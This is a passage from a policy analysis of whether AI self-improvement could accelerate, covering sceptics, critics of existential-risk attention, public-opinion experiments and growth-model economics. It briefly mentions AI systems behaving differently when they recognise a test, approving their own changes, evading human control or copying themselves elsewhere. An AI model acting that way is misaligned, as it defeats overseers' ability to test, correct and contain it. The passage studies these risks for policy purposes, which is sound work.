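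Testers also have to start over whenever the system changes, because a small improvement in one ability can destroy another. Google's driverless cars had covered almost 2.8 million kilometres in autonomous mode by June 2016, and the company was still testing them. Bentley compared the difficulty to approaching the speed of light, where each gain in speed is harder than the last.

His arithmetic is right, but nobody tests complex systems by trying every case. If testers draw a random sample of the cases a system will meet, the number of tests they need depends on the error rate they can tolerate, and hardly at all on how many cases are possible. About 3,000 tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in a thousand cases, whether there are a million possible cases or 10^100.

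Sampling works poorly where the stakes are highest. To show with the same confidence that a system fails less than once in ten million cases, testers need about 30 million tests without a failure. The sample also has to resemble the cases the system will meet later, which it won't if the system takes on new kinds of work or behaves differently when it recognises a test.

Repeated self-improvement can also make a system worse while its test score rises, as Moser and colleagues show with a simple example. Suppose a test has ten tasks and a time limit. The first version of a system solves all ten correctly but too slowly, so it scores 0 on the test although its true score is 10. Each update makes the system fast enough on one more task but makes it fail another completely. After five updates, its test score has risen from 0 to 5 and its true score has fallen from 10 to 5. This happens without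 any deception, and an occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the decline.

Testing therefore limits how quickly anyone can build AI they have good reason to trust. It does much less to slow a company that skips the tests, or an AI system left to approve its own changes, and a company in a race has an obvious reason to cut its testing short. Bentley wrote of limits on viable and *reliable* intelligence, but an unreliable system could still be better at AI research than its predecessor. His third law is a reason to expect slower progress only where somebody enforces the tests. Bentley himself wanted new safety rules and certification for each safety-critical use of AI.

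### Whether today's machines are the wrong kind

Bentley thought that every kind of AI would have to advance slowly. Other sceptics doubt that the present kind is heading towards general intelligence at all. In *Should we be afraid of AI?*, Floridi argues that nobody knows how to begin building "true AI", the thinking machine of films, because nobody understands how the brain produces intelligence. He does not claim that true AI is logically impossible, but he argues that faster versions of existing machines would not amount to it.

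Floridi cited Microsoft's chatbot Tay as evidence of the state of AI in 2016. Tay learned to repeat hateful messages from Twitter users and lasted 16 hours. He compared it to kitchen paper, which soaks up whatever it touches. He has also argued that machines tend to succeed where people have adapted the environment to them. A dishwasher, for example, has none of the skills of a person washing dishes at a sink, but it can clean plates inside a box built around its abilities.

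Tay is a poor guide to the systems of 2026, and engineers have built many systems they do not understand. Häggström pointed out to the Parliament that the builders of a successful deep-learning system usually cannot explain how it reasons. Nor does an intelligence explosion require machines to understand anything in Floridi's sense, so long as they do research well. His point about the dishwasher suggests that AI research could be easier to automate than many other jobs, because its papers, code, experimental logs and test scores are already digital and nobody has to adapt the environment to suit the machine.

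Yann LeCun has a more specific objection. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, who both signed the September paper on automated AI research. For at least ten years LeCun worked on systems that learn by predicting what comes next in a video. He hoped they would discover that the world has three dimensions and that objects move independently of one another. Prediction worked surprisingly well on text, and language models learn by predicting text.

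LeCun thinks this success has misled people. Text omits most of what a small child learns by watching and touching things. He argues that an intelligent system needs an internal model of the world in which it can try out actions before taking them. In September 2026, the French magazine Alliancy reported that he still did not consider language models a viable path to human-level intelligence (*For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*).

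This objection applies to only one path to human-level AI. LeCun expects machines to reach that level by another route and left Meta to work on it, so his view implies a delay more than an impossibility. Language models might also shorten the delay if they ran enough experiments to help find the better design he is looking for. Much of AI research consists of reading papers, writing code and interpreting results, and a system could do a lot of this without knowing how a cup falls off a table.

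He could answer that a new design is the sort of idea language models cannot produce. The evidence so far fits both views, because AI systems do a growing share of the work at Anthropic but, according to METR, cannot yet make the most important contributions on their own.

### Why capable machine researchers might still progress slowly

François Chollet, who created the widely used deep-learning software Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that there would be no intelligence explosion even if AI systems became good researchers. In the summary that Crivello reproduces in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet holds that intelligence is always adapted to a situation, and that a brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He also holds that most human intelligence is stored in civilisation, and that the environment is the current limit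 on what people can achieve. A mathematical genius born ten thousand years ago would have had no algebra to build on. A much better brain in unchanged surroundings might therefore achieve only a little more.

*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) similarly distinguishes intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems with aids such as tools.

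Chollet also argues from history. Science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments, mathematics and computers, which lead to further discoveries. If such a loop were enough for an explosion, scientific progress should have exploded long ago. Chollet thinks it has been roughly linear, despite huge growth in the number of researchers. Mind Matters (2018) reports that he expects intelligence to keep increasing at that pace as civilisation and AI advance.

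The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, responded to Chollet in early December 2017 with *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. One difficulty for the argument from environment is that brains clearly matter too. A chimpanzee raised in a human household has books and teachers within reach but does not learn algebra. An AI system would also start with most of civilisation's written knowledge, and so would every copy of it. But it would lack the results of experiments nobody has yet run, and running them takes chips and time. Chollet is probably right that the need for these experiments is the bottleneck.

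His history of science lacks a feedback loop that automation would add. Scientific discoveries have improved researchers' tools but done little to speed up the production of researchers. It takes more than twenty years to raise and educate a scientist, whereas a company can copy a trained model in minutes. The history of science is therefore limited evidence about how quickly automated research would progress. Linear progress can also be fast. If AI research stayed linear but moved ten times as quickly, a decade of change would arrive in a year. That would not be an explosion, but a parliament would have the same problem keeping up.

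The philosopher David Thorstad offers the most careful version of the sceptical case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He examines the claim that self-improving machines would quickly become many times more intelligent than the average person. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, but that its defenders rely on assumptions about growth they have not adequately supported. One of these is Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which Thorstad doubts for several reasons, including diminishing returns and bottlenecks.

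If research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, each generation of machines would have to be considerably better than the last just to keep progress at the same rate.

Bottlenecks arise because research has several necessary parts, and speeding up some leaves the others as slow as before. Suppose 90% of the time in a project goes to thinking and programming and 10% to waiting for a model to train. If AI made the thinking and programming instantaneous, the project would take a tenth of the time. Even a vastly more intelligent system could not finish it any faster unless it also shortened the training.

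*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) calls even the possibility of recursively self-improving software unproven. It also notes that improvement has final limits. Physics restricts how much any computer can calculate, and some tasks leave no room for improvement once a program has solved them completely, as has happened with draughts. But these limits do not show that intelligence must stop increasing anywhere near the human level.

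The best reply to Thorstad is that both of his mechanisms are real but weaker than he supposes. Harder discoveries slow progress only if the difficulty grows faster than the research effort, and automation could increase that effort enormously. Better researchers may also get around a bottleneck, for example by learning as much from smaller training runs. Even if the bottleneck remains, research could speed up tenfold for a while and take AI well past human ability before the acceleration ends. Thorstad has good grounds for saying that believers in an explosion have not proved their case. Whether they are wrong depends on how quickly ideas in AI get harder to find and how much of the research cannot be sped up.

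## The case that attention to the scenario does harm

Critics argue that attention to runaway self-improvement harms policy today. They make several claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The scenario may take politicians' limited time away from the harm AI already causes. The story may serve the interests of the companies that tell it. Its terms may be too vague to write into law, and policies based on it may waste money or be hard to undo. Most critics make these claims about attention to existential risk from AI in general, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Runaway self-improvement is one route to such a disaster, so the evidence often covers more than this scenario.

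### Competition for attention

The claim that attention to the scenario does harm became prominent in 2023, when heads of government began to mention superintelligence. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, O'Shaughnessy (2023) accepted that policymakers could in theory deal with present and hypothetical risks together, but thought that limited time, money and political capital would force them to choose. His main example was the voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated with leading AI developers. These covered only models more powerful than any that then existed, so the companies promised little about the products they were already selling. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly told Congress that the licensing scheme he proposed was "not for what these models are capable of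 today".

O'Shaughnessy wanted leaders to concentrate on problems that will matter however AI develops, such as privacy, fairness and civil rights. He allowed that his advice could change, since evidence might one day show superintelligence to be more than science fiction. Three years later, AI systems do a growing share of AI research, which weakens his case for waiting but does not affect his point that leaders have limited time.

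A more radical version comes from *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decisions. The paper objects to a method of setting priorities that it associates with longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of averting an extinction that would prevent a trillion future lives. Its expected benefit is ten billion lives, more than the number of people alive today. No measure against discrimination or the mistreatment of workers who train AI has an expected benefit that large, so this method always gives present harms lower priority.

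Loi and colleagues reply that the 1% is a personal judgement about something that has never happened, and that large benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh violations of basic rights. They describe a slower route to catastrophe, in which rights violations weaken democracy until it cannot coordinate against later threats. They consider this route about as plausible as the AI one and say longtermists give it far less attention.

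These are good objections to anyone who reasons from trillions of future people. Chan and colleagues' case for preparation does not depend on counting future people, because a loss of control within a few years would harm people alive now.

AlgorithmWatch says it takes long-term risks seriously too. It recommends assessments of how AI systems affect fundamental rights, research on how people use language models in particular places, and journalistic investigations. Its research on elections in Germany and Switzerland, for example, found that safeguards against misinformation did not reliably recognise regional candidates.

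### Who benefits from the story

One part of the corporate-interest argument is the suspicion that companies warn of disaster in order to advertise. Loi and colleagues add a financial reason. Profits are safe if superintelligence stays under control and no longer matter if it escapes and kills everyone. A company can therefore worry about it in public with little risk to its profits, whereas rules on discrimination or emotional manipulation would affect products it sells today.

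Critics also point to the money and political access behind work on AI risk. Loi and colleagues report that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research, and that its fellowship programme placed a fellow with the US senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich was later one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a sceptical philosophy paper, puts the money given to the Future of Life Institute for work on existential risk at over $600 million. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) similarly criticises academic research on existential risk for attracting financial backing from the technology industry. These facts show access and resources, but not what the fellow advised or whether the senators would otherwise have spent more time on present harms.

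Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the argument into steps and find most of them weak. They see no evidence that talk of existential risk caused the investment boom, and think it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT caused both the boom and the worry. They point out that tobacco and energy executives dominated policy discussions by playing risks down. A company that exaggerates the danger of its product also invites regulation. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so this reply also has an interested author.

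In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) objected to the attack on motives. He criticised a *Nature* editorial that had compared warnings about existential risk to a magician's sleight of hand. He argued that people who resent a safety warning often attack the character of those who give it, and that decision-makers should ignore such attacks unless they bear on the credibility of the advice.

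The financial argument has also weakened since AlgorithmWatch published it. OpenAI's training pause had a near-term cost, and the speed limits Amodei proposes would have one too, though nobody has yet imposed them.

The argument is stronger when it concerns who writes the rules. O'Shaughnessy warned that treating superintelligence as an urgent security problem moves decisions to bodies such as the US National Security Council and the G7. Civil-society groups, which know most about AI and civil rights, are not represented there. The abstract of *AI and the falling sky* likewise identifies a conflict of interest when technology leaders lead the public debate on ethics. This problem would remain even if those leaders were all sincere and the danger were real.

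### Vague terms and the Karlsruhe review

The most systematic support for the complaint about vagueness comes from *AI going rogue?* (2026), a literature review based mainly at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. On 27 September 2024, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil searched two large databases of academic publications, Scopus and Web of Science, for work that combined AI with terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" or "rogue AI". They found 233 publications. After they removed duplicates and papers that only touched on the subject, at least two of them read each of the remaining 81.

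They found that many papers define AGI poorly and switch from "AI" to "AGI" without explaining how one becomes the other. Some define dangerous AI by consciousness or self-awareness, which nobody knows how to measure. Others calculate probabilities and dates that make guesses look precise. Almost none discuss the chips, electricity, investment and politics that AI development depends on. They name Thorstad as one of the few exceptions.

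Bareis and colleagues turn these findings into questions that policymakers can ask about any forecast. Does it rely on success in games and benchmarks? What would count as proof that AGI had arrived? Who owns the infrastructure, and does the forecaster gain from the attention? They recommend shifting attention from the worst possible outcome to the conditions that would have to hold before it could occur, because public attention is limited and focusing on one future leaves less for other futures and present problems.

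The review is a fair warning about a body of academic writing, but a limited guide to the question in 2026. It acknowledges that its databases miss some publications, including much critical work. Its search also predates most of the evidence on automated AI research, including the work of Chan and colleagues, who discuss chips, experiments and training time at length. The review did not measure where politicians' attention went. Its introduction asserts that ties between the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen and Vice-President JD Vance helped move existential risk to the centre of US policy, which is hard to reconcile with the administration's record. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration began dismantling its predecessor's AI policies as barriers to innovation and proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules.

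Vague terms cause trouble in legislation, but legislatures can often avoid them. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 drew criticism for covering models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", in the words of a committee analysis that Bareis and colleagues quote. A rule requiring companies to report how much of their research is done by AI would need a workable definition of research, but not of superintelligence.

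### What speculation costs

In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, published by Tech Policy Press, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) argue that European taxpayers are already paying for speculation. They object to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's statements about AGI and to the expectation, in a Commission plan, that the next models will bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". They cite about €7 million over three years for GPT@EC, the Commission's own generative AI project, which runs on cloud contracts for which the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft nearly €200 million between 2020 and 2024. The EU also wants to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024 and 48% of the Dublin area's in 2023. Shrishak and Birhane want policymakers to stop repeating claims about AGI and superintelligence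 and to serve citizens instead of technology executives.

The figures only partly support this conclusion. The cloud contracts began before ChatGPT existed, and data centres also run services unrelated to AGI. More importantly, the speculation that Shrishak and Birhane attack is mostly optimistic. A government that feared runaway self-improvement would have reason to build less computing capacity.

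Hope and fear can still lead to the same policy if both lead a government to race its rivals. O'Shaughnessy worried that a belief in imminent superintelligence could push the United States to restrict chip sales to China more harshly than the benefits would justify. He also thought that requiring companies to get a government licence before training an advanced model would burden small firms and open-source developers, and would be hard to reverse once large companies had adapted to it. These were predictions, and he did not estimate the costs.

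### Experiments on public concern

Experiments can test the claim about distraction, at least among the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

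One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about existential threats from AI. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

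The table shows the effect of the existential headlines. The adjusted p-value corrects for the large number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
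| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. Only a drop of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harm suggests that the headlines distracted people from it. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants in that experiment also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

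This is good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people forget about bias or job losses. It provides little evidence about the effects of years of such coverage. It also cannot settle the critics' main complaint, because survey participants can worry more about everything at once, whereas a parliamentary committee that spends a day on superintelligence has one day fewer for anything else, and a regulator's budget is limited in the same way.

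### What legislators and news outlets discussed

There is little direct evidence on how legislators spend their time, but their documents give some indication. Migineishvili and colleagues analysed the reports of AI committees in 18 American states. None discussed the risk that AI might pursue its own goals, which appeared in 48% of the research literature used for comparison. This omission did not bring present harms much more attention, since the reports emphasised benefits over risks and treated most risks briefly. In these states, enthusiasm about AI seems to divert more attention from present harms than fear of superintelligence does.

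News coverage followed a similar pattern. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to extract 47,731 negative impacts of AI from English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks made up about 3.5% of these impacts and ranked fifth of six categories, far behind societal risks. The sample ends nearly two years before company heads called for a slowdown, so the share may well have risen since.

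Swoboda and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by looking at individual policy decisions. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses while existential risk was prominent. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, which was aimed at catastrophic risks from AI. Swoboda and colleagues also cite data showing that search interest in AI ethics held steady or grew, and that AI ethics organisations kept their funding.

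The exceptions are mostly international. The British government devoted its 2023 summit largely to extreme risks, and O'Shaughnessy complained that it did so at the expense of privacy, labour and human rights. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally deal with global problems, as climate summits do. Their examples show that governments kept working on present harms, but not how much more those governments would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Nobody has published a comparison of staff or budgets that could show this.

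### Measures that serve both concerns, and measures that do not

If the same rules dealt with present harms and runaway self-improvement, legislators would have less need to choose between them. Price argues that responsible governance has to cover both, and that decisions made now can limit the options available later. An opinion piece in TIME gives the example of independent audits, which have already exposed bias in facial recognition and could also catch a system that was evading human control. Some critics of attention to the scenario see an overlap too. According to Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, work on present problems would also reduce longer-term dangers.

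Incident reporting is probably the clearest case of a policy that addresses both current harms and those feared from more advanced AI. One reporting duty could cover a chatbot that misinforms voters and a swarm of AI agents that attacks an outside company. Good security also helps with both, because it protects users' personal data and makes it harder for anyone to steal a powerful model, or for the model to copy itself elsewhere.

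The overlap is smaller in practice than these examples suggest. An auditor looking for discrimination needs to know how a system treats different groups of people, while one looking for runaway self-improvement needs the developer's internal research records and different skills to interpret them. A single law could require both audits, but a regulator would still have to pay for both.

Other measures serve only one concern. A compute threshold, which applies rules only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, can single out the most powerful models but misses a small program that unfairly rejects job applicants. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he similarly objected that it concentrated on the largest models, while smaller, specialised ones might prove just as disruptive. Swoboda and colleagues reject most of the distraction argument but concede that some trade-offs are real.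 For example, removing bias and toxic material from training data may do a lot for people whom AI treats unfairly today but nothing to prevent a loss of control.

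## Whether improvement would speed itself up: the growth models

People who expect an intelligence explosion and people who expect slow progress largely agree that better AI adds to the effort that goes into AI research, and that discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Chalmers and Thorstad disagree, in effect, about which of the two is stronger, and economists have an equation for comparing them.

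In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed an informal model in which a system's intelligence rises at a rate equal to the "optimisation power" applied to it divided by its "recalcitrance". Optimisation power is the skilled design effort spent improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the system supplies most of the effort itself, optimisation power rises with its intelligence, and whether improvement speeds up depends on how recalcitrance changes. Bostrom acknowledged that the ratio is only qualitative until someone specifies how to measure its terms.

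### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones published the measurable version in 1995 to describe how research raises the productivity of an economy. Applied to AI, it reads:

dS/dt = k · R^λ · S^(1−β)

S is the level of AI software, which doubles when the same performance needs half the computing power. R is research effort, dS/dt is the rate at which software improves, and k is a constant that sets the timescale.

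The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for some researchers duplicating each other's work when they work in parallel. If λ were 1, doubling research effort would double progress. At 0.8, doubling effort brings only 1.74 times as much progress.

The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas become harder to find. If β were zero, a team of fixed size would improve the software by the same percentage every year. Once the software had doubled, the same team's yearly percentage improvement would fall to two-thirds of its earlier rate if β were 0.6, and to half if β were 1.0.

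If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many artificial researchers, so R grows in proportion to S. The percentage growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as software improves. If they are equal, S doubles at regular intervals. If β is larger, each doubling takes longer than the last.

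Economists often combine the exponents into a single number, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. In the long run, software doubles r times for each doubling of effort. Improvement accelerates only if r is above 1.

### A worked case

In this example, λ is 0.8 and software first doubles four months after AI takes over the research. Both numbers are illustrative.

| | β = 0.6 | β = 0.8 | β = 1.0 |
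|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort (r) | 1.33 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 | 1 | 1.15 |
| Five doublings (32 times better) | 15 months | 20 months | 27 months |
| Ten doublings (about 1,000 times) | 23 months | 40 months | 81 months |
| Twenty doublings (about 1 million times) | 29 months | 80 months | 34 years |

Each doubling of software doubles the available research effort. If β is 0.6, maintaining the pace of progress requires only 1.7 times as much effort, so progress speeds up. If β is 1.0, it requires 2.4 times as much, so progress slows.

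A modest change in β is therefore enough to turn an explosion into a slowdown, but the difference would be hard to see at first. The first two doublings take seven and a half months in the fastest case and eight and a half in the slowest, though the slowest case reaches the tenth doubling almost five years later. Early on, a regulator who saw only the software's performance, with ordinary measurement error, could not tell which one was under way.

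In the accelerating case, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many would fit into 31 months. This cannot happen in practice, because software efficiency has a limit. If that limit were only five doublings away, the value of β would shift the date software reached it by about a year. If it were twenty doublings away, β would determine whether software reached it within three years or within a generation. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden therefore model the distance to the limit as a separate factor, along with the initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research.

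*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a delay before each improvement increases research ability, which the simple equation sets at zero. This delay matters because in the accelerating case the tenth doubling takes about five weeks, while a large training run can take three months or more. Developers could keep up that pace only with improvements that need no new training run, such as more efficient ways of running an existing model.

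### What past research says about the returns

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares four ways of estimating r. The simplest divides the growth rate of research output by the growth rate of research inputs. American productivity grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014, while research inputs grew by 5.15%, which gives an r of about 0.27. A more careful statistical fit to the same data gives about 0.25. If returns are that low, progress would slow even if machines did the research. But both estimates cover an entire economy, and software could behave differently.

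The other methods are linear regression, maximum likelihood (choosing the parameter values that make the observed data most probable) and Bayesian estimation, which adds prior assumptions when data are scarce. None of them solves the main problem, which is that research effort and its results have usually risen together. Their correlation in the American data is 0.974, so for telling λ and β apart, about 67 years of figures are roughly as informative as three independent observations. Erdil and colleagues could not reject, at the usual level of significance, the hypothesis that λ is zero and the measured research effort had no effect on productivity. They conclude that anyone who thinks a growing number of researchers drove American productivity must have other reasons for believing it.

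The ratio r is easier to estimate than its parts, provided that λ is above zero, and r is enough to tell whether growth would accelerate, but not how quickly. If λ were 0.4 and β 0.3, r would be 1.33, as in the first column of the table, but five doublings would take about 17 months instead of 15.

With software, researchers also face the problem of deciding what counts as an input. A study of chess programs could count the people who work on the best ones or everyone who works on game-playing software, and in a young field the smaller group may grow much faster. Counting only people leaves out the computing power they used for experiments.

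Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a March 2025 report for Forethought, that the returns to software research could be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI systems had replaced the researchers. But their report and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* both draw heavily on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and his colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, so their agreement adds little independent evidence. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, interpret the work of Erdil and colleagues more cautiously. They accept that r could exceed 1 for software, but call the evidence imperfect and mixed.

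### The compute bottleneck

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that millions of artificial researchers would need chips to test their ideas. Whether a fixed stock of chips would stop an explosion depends on how far thinking can replace experiments.

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily computing power and labour can replace each other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of computing power to labour by σ%. If σ is above 1, the two inputs can largely replace each other, and if it is below 1, each is of little use without the other.

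The following table shows total research effort when labour grows but computing power does not. Effort starts at 1, and the two inputs have equal weight.

| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 |

When σ is 0.5, artificial researchers can at most double the research effort, R, however many there are. R then stops growing while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows even if λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6. The equation could still produce an explosion if β were negative, meaning that each discovery made the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

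The condition is also stricter in the middle case, where σ is exactly 1, because λ multiplied by labour's weight in research must exceed β. If labour and computing power have equal weights, a λ of 0.8 shrinks to 0.4, below the β of 0.6, so the accelerating case from the first table slows down instead. It would keep accelerating only if computing power's weight were below a quarter.

Even with a low σ, research effort could rise a lot before computing power became a bottleneck. If computing power had a weight of one-tenth and σ were 0.5, research effort could rise almost tenfold before levelling off. Even a temporary rise of that size could bring years of progress forward.

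Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of four companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They collected data on staff numbers, wages, computing power and its price from 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 data points, each covering one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over those years. If companies responded by buying far more of it per employee, computing power and staff are probably good substitutes. They estimated σ at 2.58, which is high enough for an explosion if r is above 1.

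Their other calculation counts experiments instead of raw computing power. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers may need to run tests near the scale of the best current models. As those models grow, each test costs more. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to wages, and the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

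The two results differ by more than chance alone would explain. Even with the larger of the two margins of error Whitfill and Wu report, the 95% ranges, about 1.3 to 3.9 and −0.9 to 0.7, do not overlap. The difference comes from the assumption about experiments. Whitfill and Wu point out that the first calculation has the better data. But accounting for the size of training runs changed its answer, which should not have happened if the calculation were correctly specified.

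The data have a serious weakness because companies do not publish how much computing power they spend on research. Whitfill and Wu assume it is one-third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a single press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds constant the number of large experiments a company could run. If the true number rose or fell over the decade, the second estimate could be badly wrong. A year later, both co-authored a paper with others that describes these findings as inconclusive.

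More researchers could design experiments better, choose them more carefully and learn more from small ones. Sceptics reply that someone eventually has to test an idea at full scale. A fixed ability to extrapolate from small tests does not help much, because it raises the number of useful experiments only once and leaves σ unchanged. But an AI that kept getting better at extrapolating could loosen the constraint.

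### A calibration from September 2026

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, nine economists (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) make the most complete attempt to put these pieces together. They ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and reserve "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical extreme in which capabilities become infinite in finite time.

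Their model treats improvement as a loop with three links. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%. The loop accelerates if the three elasticities multiply to more than 1. The simple equation includes only the third link, the returns to research effort, and replaces the other two with the assumption that effort rises in exact proportion to software.

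Cunningham and colleagues set the third link at 1 because, by the estimates they use, algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. For the first link, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale. On past trends, one extra point on the index takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency. To sustain the loop, one extra point must therefore add about 15% to research effort.

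Cunningham and colleagues know least about the remaining link, and their rough figure for it comes from Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more on the index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent. Nobody had then shown convincingly that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, engineers in an Anthropic survey reported that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overstated the gain, which would make the true figure lower still. If productivity only doubled, the figure would be about 4% per point.

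They conclude that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration, though the feedback appears to be getting stronger. This is the best available estimate, but it depends heavily on the value of 1 for the returns to research. That value is based on an estimate of progress in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. The paper also lists an estimate that covers every stage, under which algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. Using that figure and changing nothing else roughly doubles the returns and lowers the threshold to about 7% per point, below the 9% from Anthropic's survey. However, if research effort has recently more than tripled each year, the returns are lower and the threshold is higher. A possible sign of such growth is OpenAI's report in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown a hundredfold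 in six months.

The 9% figure is also an average over more than a year. If the first 12 points made engineers only 1.2 times as productive and the last four brought the rest of the fourfold gain, the average would still be 9%, but each of the last four points would have added about 35%, more than twice the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has probably been rising. *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a research note by two of them, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill of METR, calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The two found no overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks they examined, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

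### How an acceleration could run out

Even if the loop passed the threshold, it might not stay there. AI is likely to help with some parts of AI development more than others, and the parts it cannot improve then become the bottlenecks Thorstad describes. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already gets 50% of the possible performance out of a chip can at most double its performance. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a time and then stalls on whatever AI has not learned to improve.

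Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot in an orchard that helps by picking the low-hanging fruit. They expect AI to help most where checking an answer takes few resources, such as when engineers try to make a finished model run faster. Judging a new model design takes more, because somebody has to train the model first.

METR's work on NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as quickly as possible, gives this picture some experimental support. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents*, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that a further 1% improvement took people roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500 of work, but stressed that this number is very uncertain. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to speed up a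 version that people had already improved many times. The agents found their first gains cheaply, but their returns fell much faster than those of human researchers and had nearly vanished after a few thousand dollars per run. One small model and a well-explored problem are a narrow basis for predictions about a whole company's research, but the result suggests that running more copies of the same AI for longer may add little unless the AI itself gets better.

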